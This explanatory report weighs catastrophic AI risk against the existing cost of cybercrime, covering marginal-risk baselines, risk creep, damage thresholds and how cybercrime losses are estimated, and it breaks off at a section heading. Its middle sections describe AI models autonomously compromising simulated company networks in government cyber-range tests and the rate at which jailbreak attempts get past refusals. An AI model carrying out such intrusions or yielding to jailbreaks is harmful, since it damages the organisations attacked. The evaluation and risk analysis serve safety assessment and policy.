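# Comparing catastrophic risk from AI with the harm already done by cyberattacks and data theft

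## What is being compared, and why

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI systems cause harm too great for a society to absorb readily, such as mass deaths, a long failure of power or payments, or the loss of human control over the systems. Most of that harm, if it comes, lies in the future, so people who try to judge it compare it with something familiar. A common choice is the damage that human attackers already do by breaking into computer networks, stealing data and disrupting services. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year. The question is then whether a new AI system that would add, say, $10 billion a year to that cost counts as a catastrophic danger.

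An extra $10 billion a year would raise the estimated worldwide cost of cybercrime by 2%. That increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. But $10 billion is still a lot of money, and few governments would allow any other new product that did so much damage every year. Both comparisons leave out how the damage would occur. One attack that shuts the hospitals of a large country is very different from an extra $10 billion of petty fraud, even if an economist prices the two the same.

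### The terms of the comparison

A baseline is the level of harm, real or assumed, to which someone compares the harm from AI. In the example, it is $500 billion. Absolute risk is all the harm expected in a world with the AI system, whatever its cause, which here is $510 billion. Marginal risk is the harm expected with the system minus the harm expected without it, which is $10 billion. Someone who cites the $510 billion in an argument about the AI system blames it for $500 billion of harm from crime that would have happened anyway.

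Marginal risk can also be negative, because defenders use AI too. In November 2026, OpenAI released *GPT-6 Cyber*, a model it trained to find exploitable software flaws and develop fixes for them. If such tools prevent more damage than attackers add by using AI, the world with AI has less cybercrime than the world without it. Lukošiūtė and colleagues think defence may cancel part of the attackers' gain, but they don't say how much.

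Uplift is the increase that AI brings to an attacker's success rate, number of attacks or damage per attack. Because these multiply, 10% more attempts, a 10% higher success rate and 10% more damage per successful attack would together raise total losses by about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, but thinks it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want. That is mostly a forecast about how many attacks there will be and how little each will cost the attacker.

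The last term, expected annual damage, is the average yearly loss, with each possible event weighted by its probability. It combines frequent small losses and rare large ones in a single sum. In an invented country, 100,000 attacks succeed each year and cost $10,000 each. The country also faces a 1% chance each year of one very large attack that would cost $50 billion. A new AI system then increases the number of successful small attacks by a tenth and raises the chance of the very large one from 1% to 2%.

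| | Without the AI system | With the AI system | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attacks | 100,000 × $10,000 = $1.0 billion | 110,000 × $10,000 = $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| One very large attack | 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion | 2% × $50 billion = $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected annual damage | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.6 billion |

Five-sixths of the marginal risk comes from an event that, even with the AI system, happens in only 2 years out of 100. An official who checked the accounts for an ordinary year would see that losses had risen from $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion, and might reasonably conclude that the system had made little difference, because those accounts, though accurate, leave out the rare event.

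### Many small losses or one very large one

Expected annual damage is useful for comparing very different harms, but it ignores whether the damage comes as many small losses or one huge one. A million frauds a year at $10,000 each and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack both come to $10 billion. Most fraud victims can get some help, because banks, insurers, courts and police are still working, but a trillion-dollar attack would hit those institutions too. An insurer can also price the frauds from last year's claims. There are no such claims for the trillion-dollar attack, so the 1% has to be estimated without a count of past cases.

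Incident figures show that few cyberattacks are very serious. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 337 of them needed the agency's support and it classed 80, about one in 23, as nationally significant. These are only the attacks that somebody thought worth reporting to a national agency, so the share of all attacks that are this serious must be far smaller.

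AI companies have tended to write their safety policies for single large events. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a summary of the study from the research organisation GovAI that put the yearly cost at about $500 billion, points out that most of the harm from cybercrime accumulates through incidents that are each too small to trigger such a policy. An AI system could therefore raise the worldwide cost of cybercrime by a fifth, or about $100 billion a year, without causing any event that people would call a catastrophe. The law may be broader than the companies' policies. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess, and according to the study, this could include AI that multiplies small attacks.

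Both kinds of harm deserve attention, but they should be counted separately. This makes the opening question easier to answer. If the $10 billion is a near-certain addition to fraud, the AI system is a costly nuisance on top of a much larger one. If it is the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, most people would call the system a catastrophic danger, and it would not matter that $10 billion is only 2% of existing cybercrime losses.

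### Three arguments from existing harm

People draw different conclusions from the record of human cyberattacks. Some argue that AI adds little because attackers already break into networks and steal data without it. Others argue that a catastrophe through hacking is unlikely because decades of hacking haven't caused one. Still others point to how much damage human hackers have already done and conclude that AI could do at least as much.

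All of these arguments compare AI with human attackers, so they depend on what AI systems can do when someone uses them to attack a network. Those capabilities changed a good deal during 2026.

### What leading AI systems can do in an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these as simulated networks, built by experts, in which a model must complete an attack by itself, starting from initial access. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly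 defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also become the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

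AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The models had to work out for themselves how to gain administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost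 about $50. AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no team, human or AI, watching for intruders and responding to them. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The runs are therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of how it would get in.

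AISI, however, calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or human help could all improve the results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He gave no figure for that share, and without one nobody can convert a result on a test range into dollars of expected damage.

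OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has its own scale, which sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. In cybersecurity, the level above "High" is "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target given only a broad goal. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met this definition, and in September it designated Astra its first Critical model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reported some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during testing.

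A model with the Critical label can still fail against some targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports its own tests against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular classes as Elite. OpenAI has also found that two further models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the Critical threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes this finding from the safety document that OpenAI published on 17 November.

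At least for now, a model can do more in a laboratory than a criminal can get it to do. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack. In tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, by OpenAI's own count, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a real improvement, but about one request in twelve still gets through, and OpenAI chose the requests. Refusals also protect nobody once a comparable model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download it and run it without the developer's controls. Such models trail the leading ones by four to six months, according to AISI's figures, and Haigh expects them to reach abilities like Astra's during 2027. Help Net Security reported that he advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

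## Choosing the baseline and the amount of harm that matters

Even if someone managed to convert a model's test results into dollars of expected damage, whether that amount was alarming would still depend on what the AI system is compared with and how much added harm should change a decision. People who answer those two questions differently can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether a company should release the model.

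### Where the marginal-risk approach came from

Engineers compared new risks with existing ones long before AI companies did. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French name means "globally at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as the best existing one.

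In AI, the approach owes much to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk a developer adds by letting anyone download a model. Showing that a model can help someone write a phishing email doesn't answer that question, because people could already write phishing emails. They proposed a six-step assessment. An analyst identifies the threat, works out how serious it already is without open models, and checks how well existing defences contain it. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk open models add, asks how easily defenders could cope with it, and records the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on misuse and found that the research couldn't establish how much risk open models added.

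Their comparison was with closed models and older technology such as search engines. Companies then applied the idea of marginal risk to their own models, partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their total probability, but a developer can test whether people do better at a task with a model than without it. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They point out that no regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

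*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new ones, such as an AI system going rogue. It also recommends giving the increase as an amount and not only as a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 5% increase adds $25 billion, while the same increase in a type of crime that costs $100 million a year adds $5 million.

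### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A pre-AI baseline assumes that attackers have no modern AI systems and might, for example, limit them to the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline assumes that they already have the most dangerous AI systems now available. The distinction comes from *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper by Alaga and Chen. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

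The choice of baseline can make a large difference to a model's marginal risk. Suppose attackers without AI would cause $500 billion of damage a year, existing models raise this to $550 billion, and a new model would raise it to $560 billion. The new model's marginal risk is $60 billion on the pre-AI baseline and $10 billion on the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, so the public learns very little from either one if the company reporting it doesn't name the baseline.

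The post-AI figure measures the effect of the company's decision. If the company withholds the new model, it prevents $10 billion of damage, not $60 billion, because criminals still have the older models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gives further reasons against a fixed historical standard in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. Such a standard could hold back a careful developer while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. It also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

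But a company can't assume that its own safeguards no longer matter because a rival's are weak. Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing those safeguards would leave the level of misuse unchanged only if criminals already know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, since models with different strengths can do more in combination. The company would also have to judge the rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and developers have trouble judging even their own.

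A pre-AI baseline shows how much harm AI has added in total, which a government needs to know when deciding whether the whole industry requires stricter rules. The baseline does not change, so assessments from different years can be compared. However, using it to assess a new model counts harm that older models would have caused anyway. It also becomes harder to use over time, because fewer attackers and defenders work without AI, and how they would perform without it increasingly has to be guessed.

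In 2025, AI companies were split between fixed baselines and baselines that changed as other models were released, and some used elements of both. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. But it could reconsider its required safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Microsoft compared a new model with the tools and information already available, including open-weight models, and Meta looked for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other leading models. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and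 stay more protective than the competitor.

A "post-AI" baseline can still be defined in different ways. A company could include its own earlier models or only those of its competitors, and it could include models that it expects competitors to release soon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include these expected releases, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to do the same.

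### How small increases add up

Suppose cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year. Developers then release ten models in succession, and each raises the yearly damage by 5% over the level after the previous release. The table shows what an analyst would report for some of the models on each baseline.

| Model | Yearly damage after release | Added since the previous model (post-AI baseline) | Added since the start (pre-AI baseline) |
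|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $525.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 2nd | $551.3 billion | $26.3 billion | $51.3 billion |
| 4th | $607.8 billion | $28.9 billion | $107.8 billion |
| 7th | $703.6 billion | $33.5 billion | $203.6 billion |
| 10th | $814.4 billion | $38.8 billion | $314.4 billion |

No single model adds more than $39 billion, but together the ten add about $314 billion, or 63%. If the company or the law sets its limit at $100 billion, the fourth model crosses it on the pre-AI baseline, but none of the ten crosses it on the post-AI baseline. If the releases continued at the same rate, the thirtieth model would be the first to add $100 billion by itself, and by then cybercrime would cost more than $2 trillion a year.

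Alaga and Chen describe this danger, in which each model can look safe while the models together become unacceptably dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a frog not noticing that the water is getting hotter. The example above simplifies by assuming that every model helps attackers more than defenders, and by the same proportion. In reality, some models could lower the risk. But a post-AI baseline would still hide the accumulated increase whenever most models raised it.

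It would also reward developers for releasing models more often. If they reached the same final capability through twenty releases instead of ten, each release would add between about $12 billion and $20 billion, and the total would still be $314 billion. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it goes up by about 10%. The post also argues on moral grounds that a laboratory whose poor security risks starting a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless.

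Williams and colleagues make a similar point with a legal example. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure there. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

In the LessWrong post, the author reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. A commenter countered with an example of three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe, and that system settles the outcome for everyone. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer (0.8 × 0.9), 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three.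 The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points, far below a third of the total. The author accepted the correction and noted that developers' risks are also correlated, because they use similar technology.

In one respect, though, the reply makes the original complaint more serious. The third developer adds little risk because the world is already in terrible danger, so a rule based only on marginal risk would be most permissive when the total risk was highest. The commenter agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of developers coordinating to stop. Such a catastrophe can happen only once, whereas ordinary cybercrime can be repeated, and each fraud adds to the losses. The contributions of successive models to cybercrime therefore do add up, much as they do in the table.

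The post-AI baseline is still the right one for working out what a particular release would change, but it needs to be used alongside a running total of the risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because no company controls the aggregate risk.

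### Projecting harm without AI

A fixed baseline can overstate the harm caused by AI, while a moving one can understate it. Cybercrime would have changed after 2023 even if nobody had released another model, because more people and businesses moved online and criminals found new ways to collect payment. An analyst can allow for this by projecting how harm would have grown without AI and comparing actual harm with the projection.

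Suppose an official knows only that yearly losses were $500 billion at the start and $814 billion five years later. If the official used the starting figure as the baseline, the whole $314 billion increase would be attributed to AI. But if losses would have grown by 3% a year anyway, they would have reached about $580 billion, which leaves about $235 billion for AI. At 5% a year the remainder is about $176 billion, and at 8% it is only about $80 billion. If the limit is $100 billion, AI has crossed it assuming 5% growth but not assuming 8%.

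Comparing actual losses with those expected in a world without AI is the most accurate method in principle, because it measures what AI itself changed. But nobody can observe that world, and the records of past losses are too poor to say with confidence how fast losses were growing. A cautious analyst would therefore give results for several growth rates. Anyone who gives only one should explain where it came from, especially if a company that sells AI models chose it.

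### How much added harm would change a decision

A damage threshold is the amount of harm at which a law or a company's safety policy calls for action. Published thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has one of the lowest thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs an AI system through each stage of an attack may fall outside that part of the definition, however much the attack costs. New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of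 damage, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

Among the companies, xAI uses amounts of the same order. Its framework defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 addresses much larger harm, namely the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum puts catastrophic economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. This is close to the threshold in the British government's National Risk Register, which is tens of billions of pounds of damage or more than 1,000 deaths.

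Several other texts give no amount for cyberattacks, and the table lists them alongside those that do. The company entries are from versions published in 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

| Text | Amount of harm | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses | One incident |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or $1 billion | One event |
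| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Could include accumulated harm |
| Anthropic | No figure for cyberattacks | Ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale", without a figure | Added expected harm, which could accumulate |
| Meta | No figure | Break-ins to well-protected networks, attacks on undiscovered software flaws, and widespread fraud |
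| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, possibly including many smaller ones |

Whether a threshold applies to one incident or a year's losses can matter more than the dollar amount. The first of the ten models in the earlier example adds $25 billion a year in damage, 25 times California's $1 billion threshold. But if that damage consists of frauds at $10,000 each, no single incident comes close to the threshold. Lukošiūtė and colleagues calculate that an extra $1 billion a year would raise a $500 billion baseline by only 0.2%. If the $1 billion threshold applied to yearly totals, nearly any useful model might cross it, and nobody could measure whether it had.

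OpenAI's framework includes both kinds of harm, at different levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reports the company's reasoning that a High model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", meaning an accumulation of ordinary crime. At the Critical level, the concern is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. Meta's framework also covers both, because it treats widespread losses from automated scams as an outcome in its own right. The industry has not settled how to compare the two, and a separate Frontier Model Forum report on cyber risks leaves open how to weigh help that reaches many novice attackers against help that lets one attacker cause enormous harm.

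The EU code is even less clear. It leaves room for accumulated harm, and it appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect a model from theft and tampering. Williams and colleagues are less sure whether companies may make the same comparison when choosing safeguards against harmful use.

### Capability tests in place of damage estimates

Companies rarely estimate harm in dollars before they act. Most of them use capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. The Frontier Model Forum defends these thresholds as a compromise, arguing that capabilities are easier to measure than risks and indicate danger better than the amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical based only on what the model could do, without having to estimate how much damage would follow.

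A capability threshold can still include a baseline. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research and tools. As those tools improve, a model must do more to meet the threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical contains no such comparison, so a model that meets it today would still meet it next year, whatever competitors had released. OpenAI takes competitors into account only afterwards, when it decides which safeguards to require.

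Jackson and colleagues criticise the companies' cyber thresholds for unclear baselines and vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They also think the focus on new and spectacular abilities distracts from gradual improvements in common attacks. A few developers have been more precise. Magic, which builds AI for programming, set one part of its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

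OpenAI's current thresholds may not last either. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Safeguards at this level add substantial computing overhead, about 20% for the company's new monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors models from research through to public release.

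### Attaching a probability to the threshold

A capability threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, even though the evidence behind it is uncertain and the harm depends on many things besides the model. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that affect an outcome, with links showing how they affect one another and probabilities for the states each could be in. Analysts can use it to combine test results, crime data and expert opinion, and revise the probabilities when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing. They want developers to monitor several routes to harm together, and don't propose a single threshold for all cyber risks.

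A small invented network shows how this would work. A company decides not to release a model if it has more than a 5% chance of adding $10 billion or more to yearly losses. Tests suggest an 80% chance that the model can run a whole fraud campaign by itself. If it can, there is a 50% chance that criminals get past the safeguards and use it widely. If both are true, experts put the chance of $10 billion or more in added losses at 30%. Otherwise, they put it at 2%.

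The chance that both happen is 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the chance of crossing the damage threshold is 0.4 × 30% plus 0.6 × 2%, or 13.2%. The company should not release the model. If better safeguards cut the chance of wide criminal use from 50% to 10%, the chance of crossing the threshold falls to 4.2%, and the company could release it. A capability threshold would have led to the same decision in both cases, because the model's abilities had not changed.

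The 30% deserves the most scrutiny in this calculation because it is a judgement about how criminals, victims and defenders would behave once the model was in use, whereas tests can inform the 80% and attempts to break the safeguards can inform the 50%. If the 30% were really 10%, the risk without the better safeguards would fall from 13.2% to 5.2%, barely over the company's limit.

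## Adding up the yearly cost of existing cybercrime

The examples so far use a cost of $500 billion a year for existing cybercrime, but published totals range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. An AI system that adds $10 billion a year would raise a $50 billion total by 20% and a $10 trillion total by 0.1%. Someone can therefore make the same system look much more or less dangerous by choosing a different total.

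### What counts as a cost

Lukošiūtė and colleagues divide the cost of cybercrime into four kinds. Direct costs are money that ends up with criminals, such as ransoms and stolen savings. Response costs are what victims spend on investigation, repairs, lawyers and new equipment after an attack. Defence costs are spending on prevention. Indirect costs are later losses, such as missed sales, stolen ideas and damaged trust.

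Suppose ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, halts work at a manufacturer. The company pays a $200,000 ransom, spends $500,000 on investigators and new machines, then spends $300,000 on better security, and loses $4 million in orders. The FBI's complaint figures would normally include only the $200,000 ransom. Lukošiūtė and colleagues would count $1 million, leaving out the lost orders because they consider indirect costs too hard to estimate. Counting everything would give $5 million, 25 times the FBI's figure.

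The definition of cybercrime matters just as much. Lukošiūtė and colleagues include both cyber-dependent crime, which targets machines, data or networks, and cyber-assisted crime, which is mainly fraud. One of their reasons is that thieves often steal personal data to sell to fraudsters, so much of the harm from a data breach reaches the public as fraud.

Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI classes five types of crime as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and the hijacking of phone numbers. Together they account for about $518 million, or 2.5% of the total. A cost estimate based on these figures is therefore about 40 times larger if it includes all online crime than if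 it includes only hacking. AISI's cyber ranges test how well a model breaks into networks, whereas most of these losses come from deceiving people.

### From known cases to a world total

To estimate the yearly cost of cybercrime, an analyst takes each type of crime and multiplies the number of possible victims by the share who become victims in a year and by their average loss, then adds up the results. Census offices and business registers supply good figures for the number of possible victims, but the other two figures are much harder to get.

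Lukošiūtė and colleagues collected 27 estimates. They took seven directly from other organisations and worked out 20 from other people's data. Eleven start from victimisation surveys, which ask a sample of people or firms whether criminals attacked them and what it cost. Five start from complaints to the authorities, two from payments into criminals' cryptocurrency accounts, and one from what scammers earn. Four use economic models. The remaining four come from companies that don't publish their methods.

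Most victims never file a complaint. The head of IC3 said that complaints in 2016 represented only 10% to 12% of American victims, and Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at about 14%. Surveys include people who never complained, but they depend on victims' own loss estimates, which researchers rarely verify. Some victims also get their money back after reporting a loss. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million in 2025, about 3% of the losses reported to the FBI that year, so under-reporting distorts the FBI's total much more than recoveries do.

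Databases of known attacks contain the cases that made the news or that companies had to disclose by law. These tend to be expensive, so an analyst who applies their average cost to every business will overestimate the total. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish large figures, which bring publicity and make their products seem more necessary.

### The estimate for businesses

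Lukošiūtė and colleagues started their estimate of business losses from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, which covered 2,180 randomly selected businesses. In the previous 12 months, 43% had identified a breach or attack. Of these, 16% had suffered a harmful outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and their most disruptive breach had cost them £8,260 on average. The table shows the rest of the calculation, up to a world total.

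| Step | Factor | Result so far | Basis for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses with a breach or attack | 43% | 43% of businesses | Survey |
| Of those, businesses with a harmful outcome | 16% | 6.9% of businesses | Survey |
| Average cost of the worst breach | £8,260 | £568 per business | Survey |
| Pounds to dollars | 1.28 | $727 per business | Exchange rate |
| From the worst breach to all breaches in the year | 3 | $2,182 per business | Judgement |
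| British businesses with employees | 1.4 million | $3.1 billion | Official statistics |
| Adding the public sector | 1.8 | $5.5 billion | Judgement, from government spending |
| From Britain to the world | 32 | $176 billion | Judgement, from GDP |

Lukošiūtė and colleagues round the result up to $200 billion. The extra $24 billion is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it is more than twice what the AI system in the opening example would add to the yearly cost of cybercrime.

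Without the three judgements, the calculation gives about $1 billion, the cost of the worst breaches at British businesses. The judgements multiply this by about 173. The factor of 3, which converts the cost of the worst breach into the cost of all breaches, has the least evidence behind it because the survey didn't ask for the total. The factor would be 1 if the worst breach did all the damage, and 20 if the roughly 20 attacks that an affected business experiences in a year were all equally costly. Lukošiūtė and colleagues chose 3 because they expect a few incidents to cause most of the damage.

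| Factor | World business losses | Total, with $300 billion for individuals and defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $59 billion | $359 billion |
| 2 | $117 billion | $417 billion |
| 3 | $176 billion | $476 billion |
| 5 | $293 billion | $593 billion |
| 10 | $587 billion | $887 billion |
| 20 | $1,173 billion | $1,473 billion |

A low factor seems more likely. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) estimates that British businesses experienced 5.19 million cybercrimes in a year, and that all but about 70,000 were phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving away money or information. Most repeated attacks are therefore phishing, and few of them can cost as much as a company's worst breach. But this evidence isn't enough to tell a factor of 2 from a factor of 5, a difference that changes the world total by $176 billion.

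The factor for the public sector is probably too high. Government spending equals about 44% of British GDP, so Lukošiūtė and colleagues divided by the remaining 56%, which gives a factor of 1.8. But much of that spending goes on pensions and benefits, which people then spend at private businesses. If public bodies made up a fifth of the economy, the factor would be 1.25 and the world total about $122 billion.

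The final step assumes that a country's losses are proportional to its GDP. Lukošiūtė and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. They cite the security company Kaspersky, which found less ransomware than average in Russia and neighbouring countries, probably because many ransomware gangs operate from Russia.

### How much weight the survey can bear

The £8,260 is one of several averages from the 2025 survey. The average cost of a business's worst breach was £1,600, according to SC Media UK. It rises to £3,550 if businesses whose worst breach cost nothing are left out, and to £8,260 if only those with a harmful outcome are counted. Each average applies only to the businesses it covers, so applying £8,260 to all 43% of businesses with a breach would overstate the world total, at $1.1 trillion.

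As a check on the calculation, multiplying the £1,600 average by 43% gives £688 per business, compared with £568 in the table, and the remaining steps then produce $213 billion. The two results are reasonably close, but they come from the same sample, so both would be too low if the survey missed the largest losses.

The survey could easily have missed the most expensive breaches. Fewer than 80 large businesses supplied cost figures, and the survey counts any firm with at least 250 employees as large, although some employ more than 100,000. One disastrous breach at such a company could change the average a great deal. The averages for charities are similarly unstable. The average cost of a charity's worst breach rose from £460 in 2024 to £3,240 in 2025, according to SC Media UK. That sevenfold rise is more likely to come from a few expensive cases in the sample than from a change in crime.

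The 2026 edition again found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack. Of these, 19% had a harmful outcome, which the UK government describes as consistent with the previous year's 16%. But if everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the three-point difference would raise the world total from $176 billion to $209 billion. An analyst could mistake this $33 billion for a real increase in crime, or even for the effect of AI.

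In the summary of the 2026 edition, the median cost of a business's worst breach was £0, three-quarters of businesses put the cost at £200 or less, and the most expensive 5% of cases cost at least £4,000. Scaling up a median of £0 gives £0, so these figures can't replace the average in the calculation. But they show that most breaches cost little and that a small minority account for most of the losses. The UK government says these expensive cases are difficult to measure reliably in a survey of this size.

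In its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation calls the statistics clear and insightful but criticises how they present uncertainty. It wants the government to state the margins of error plainly. Those margins matter even more when the results are multiplied by 173.

### The estimate for individuals and defence

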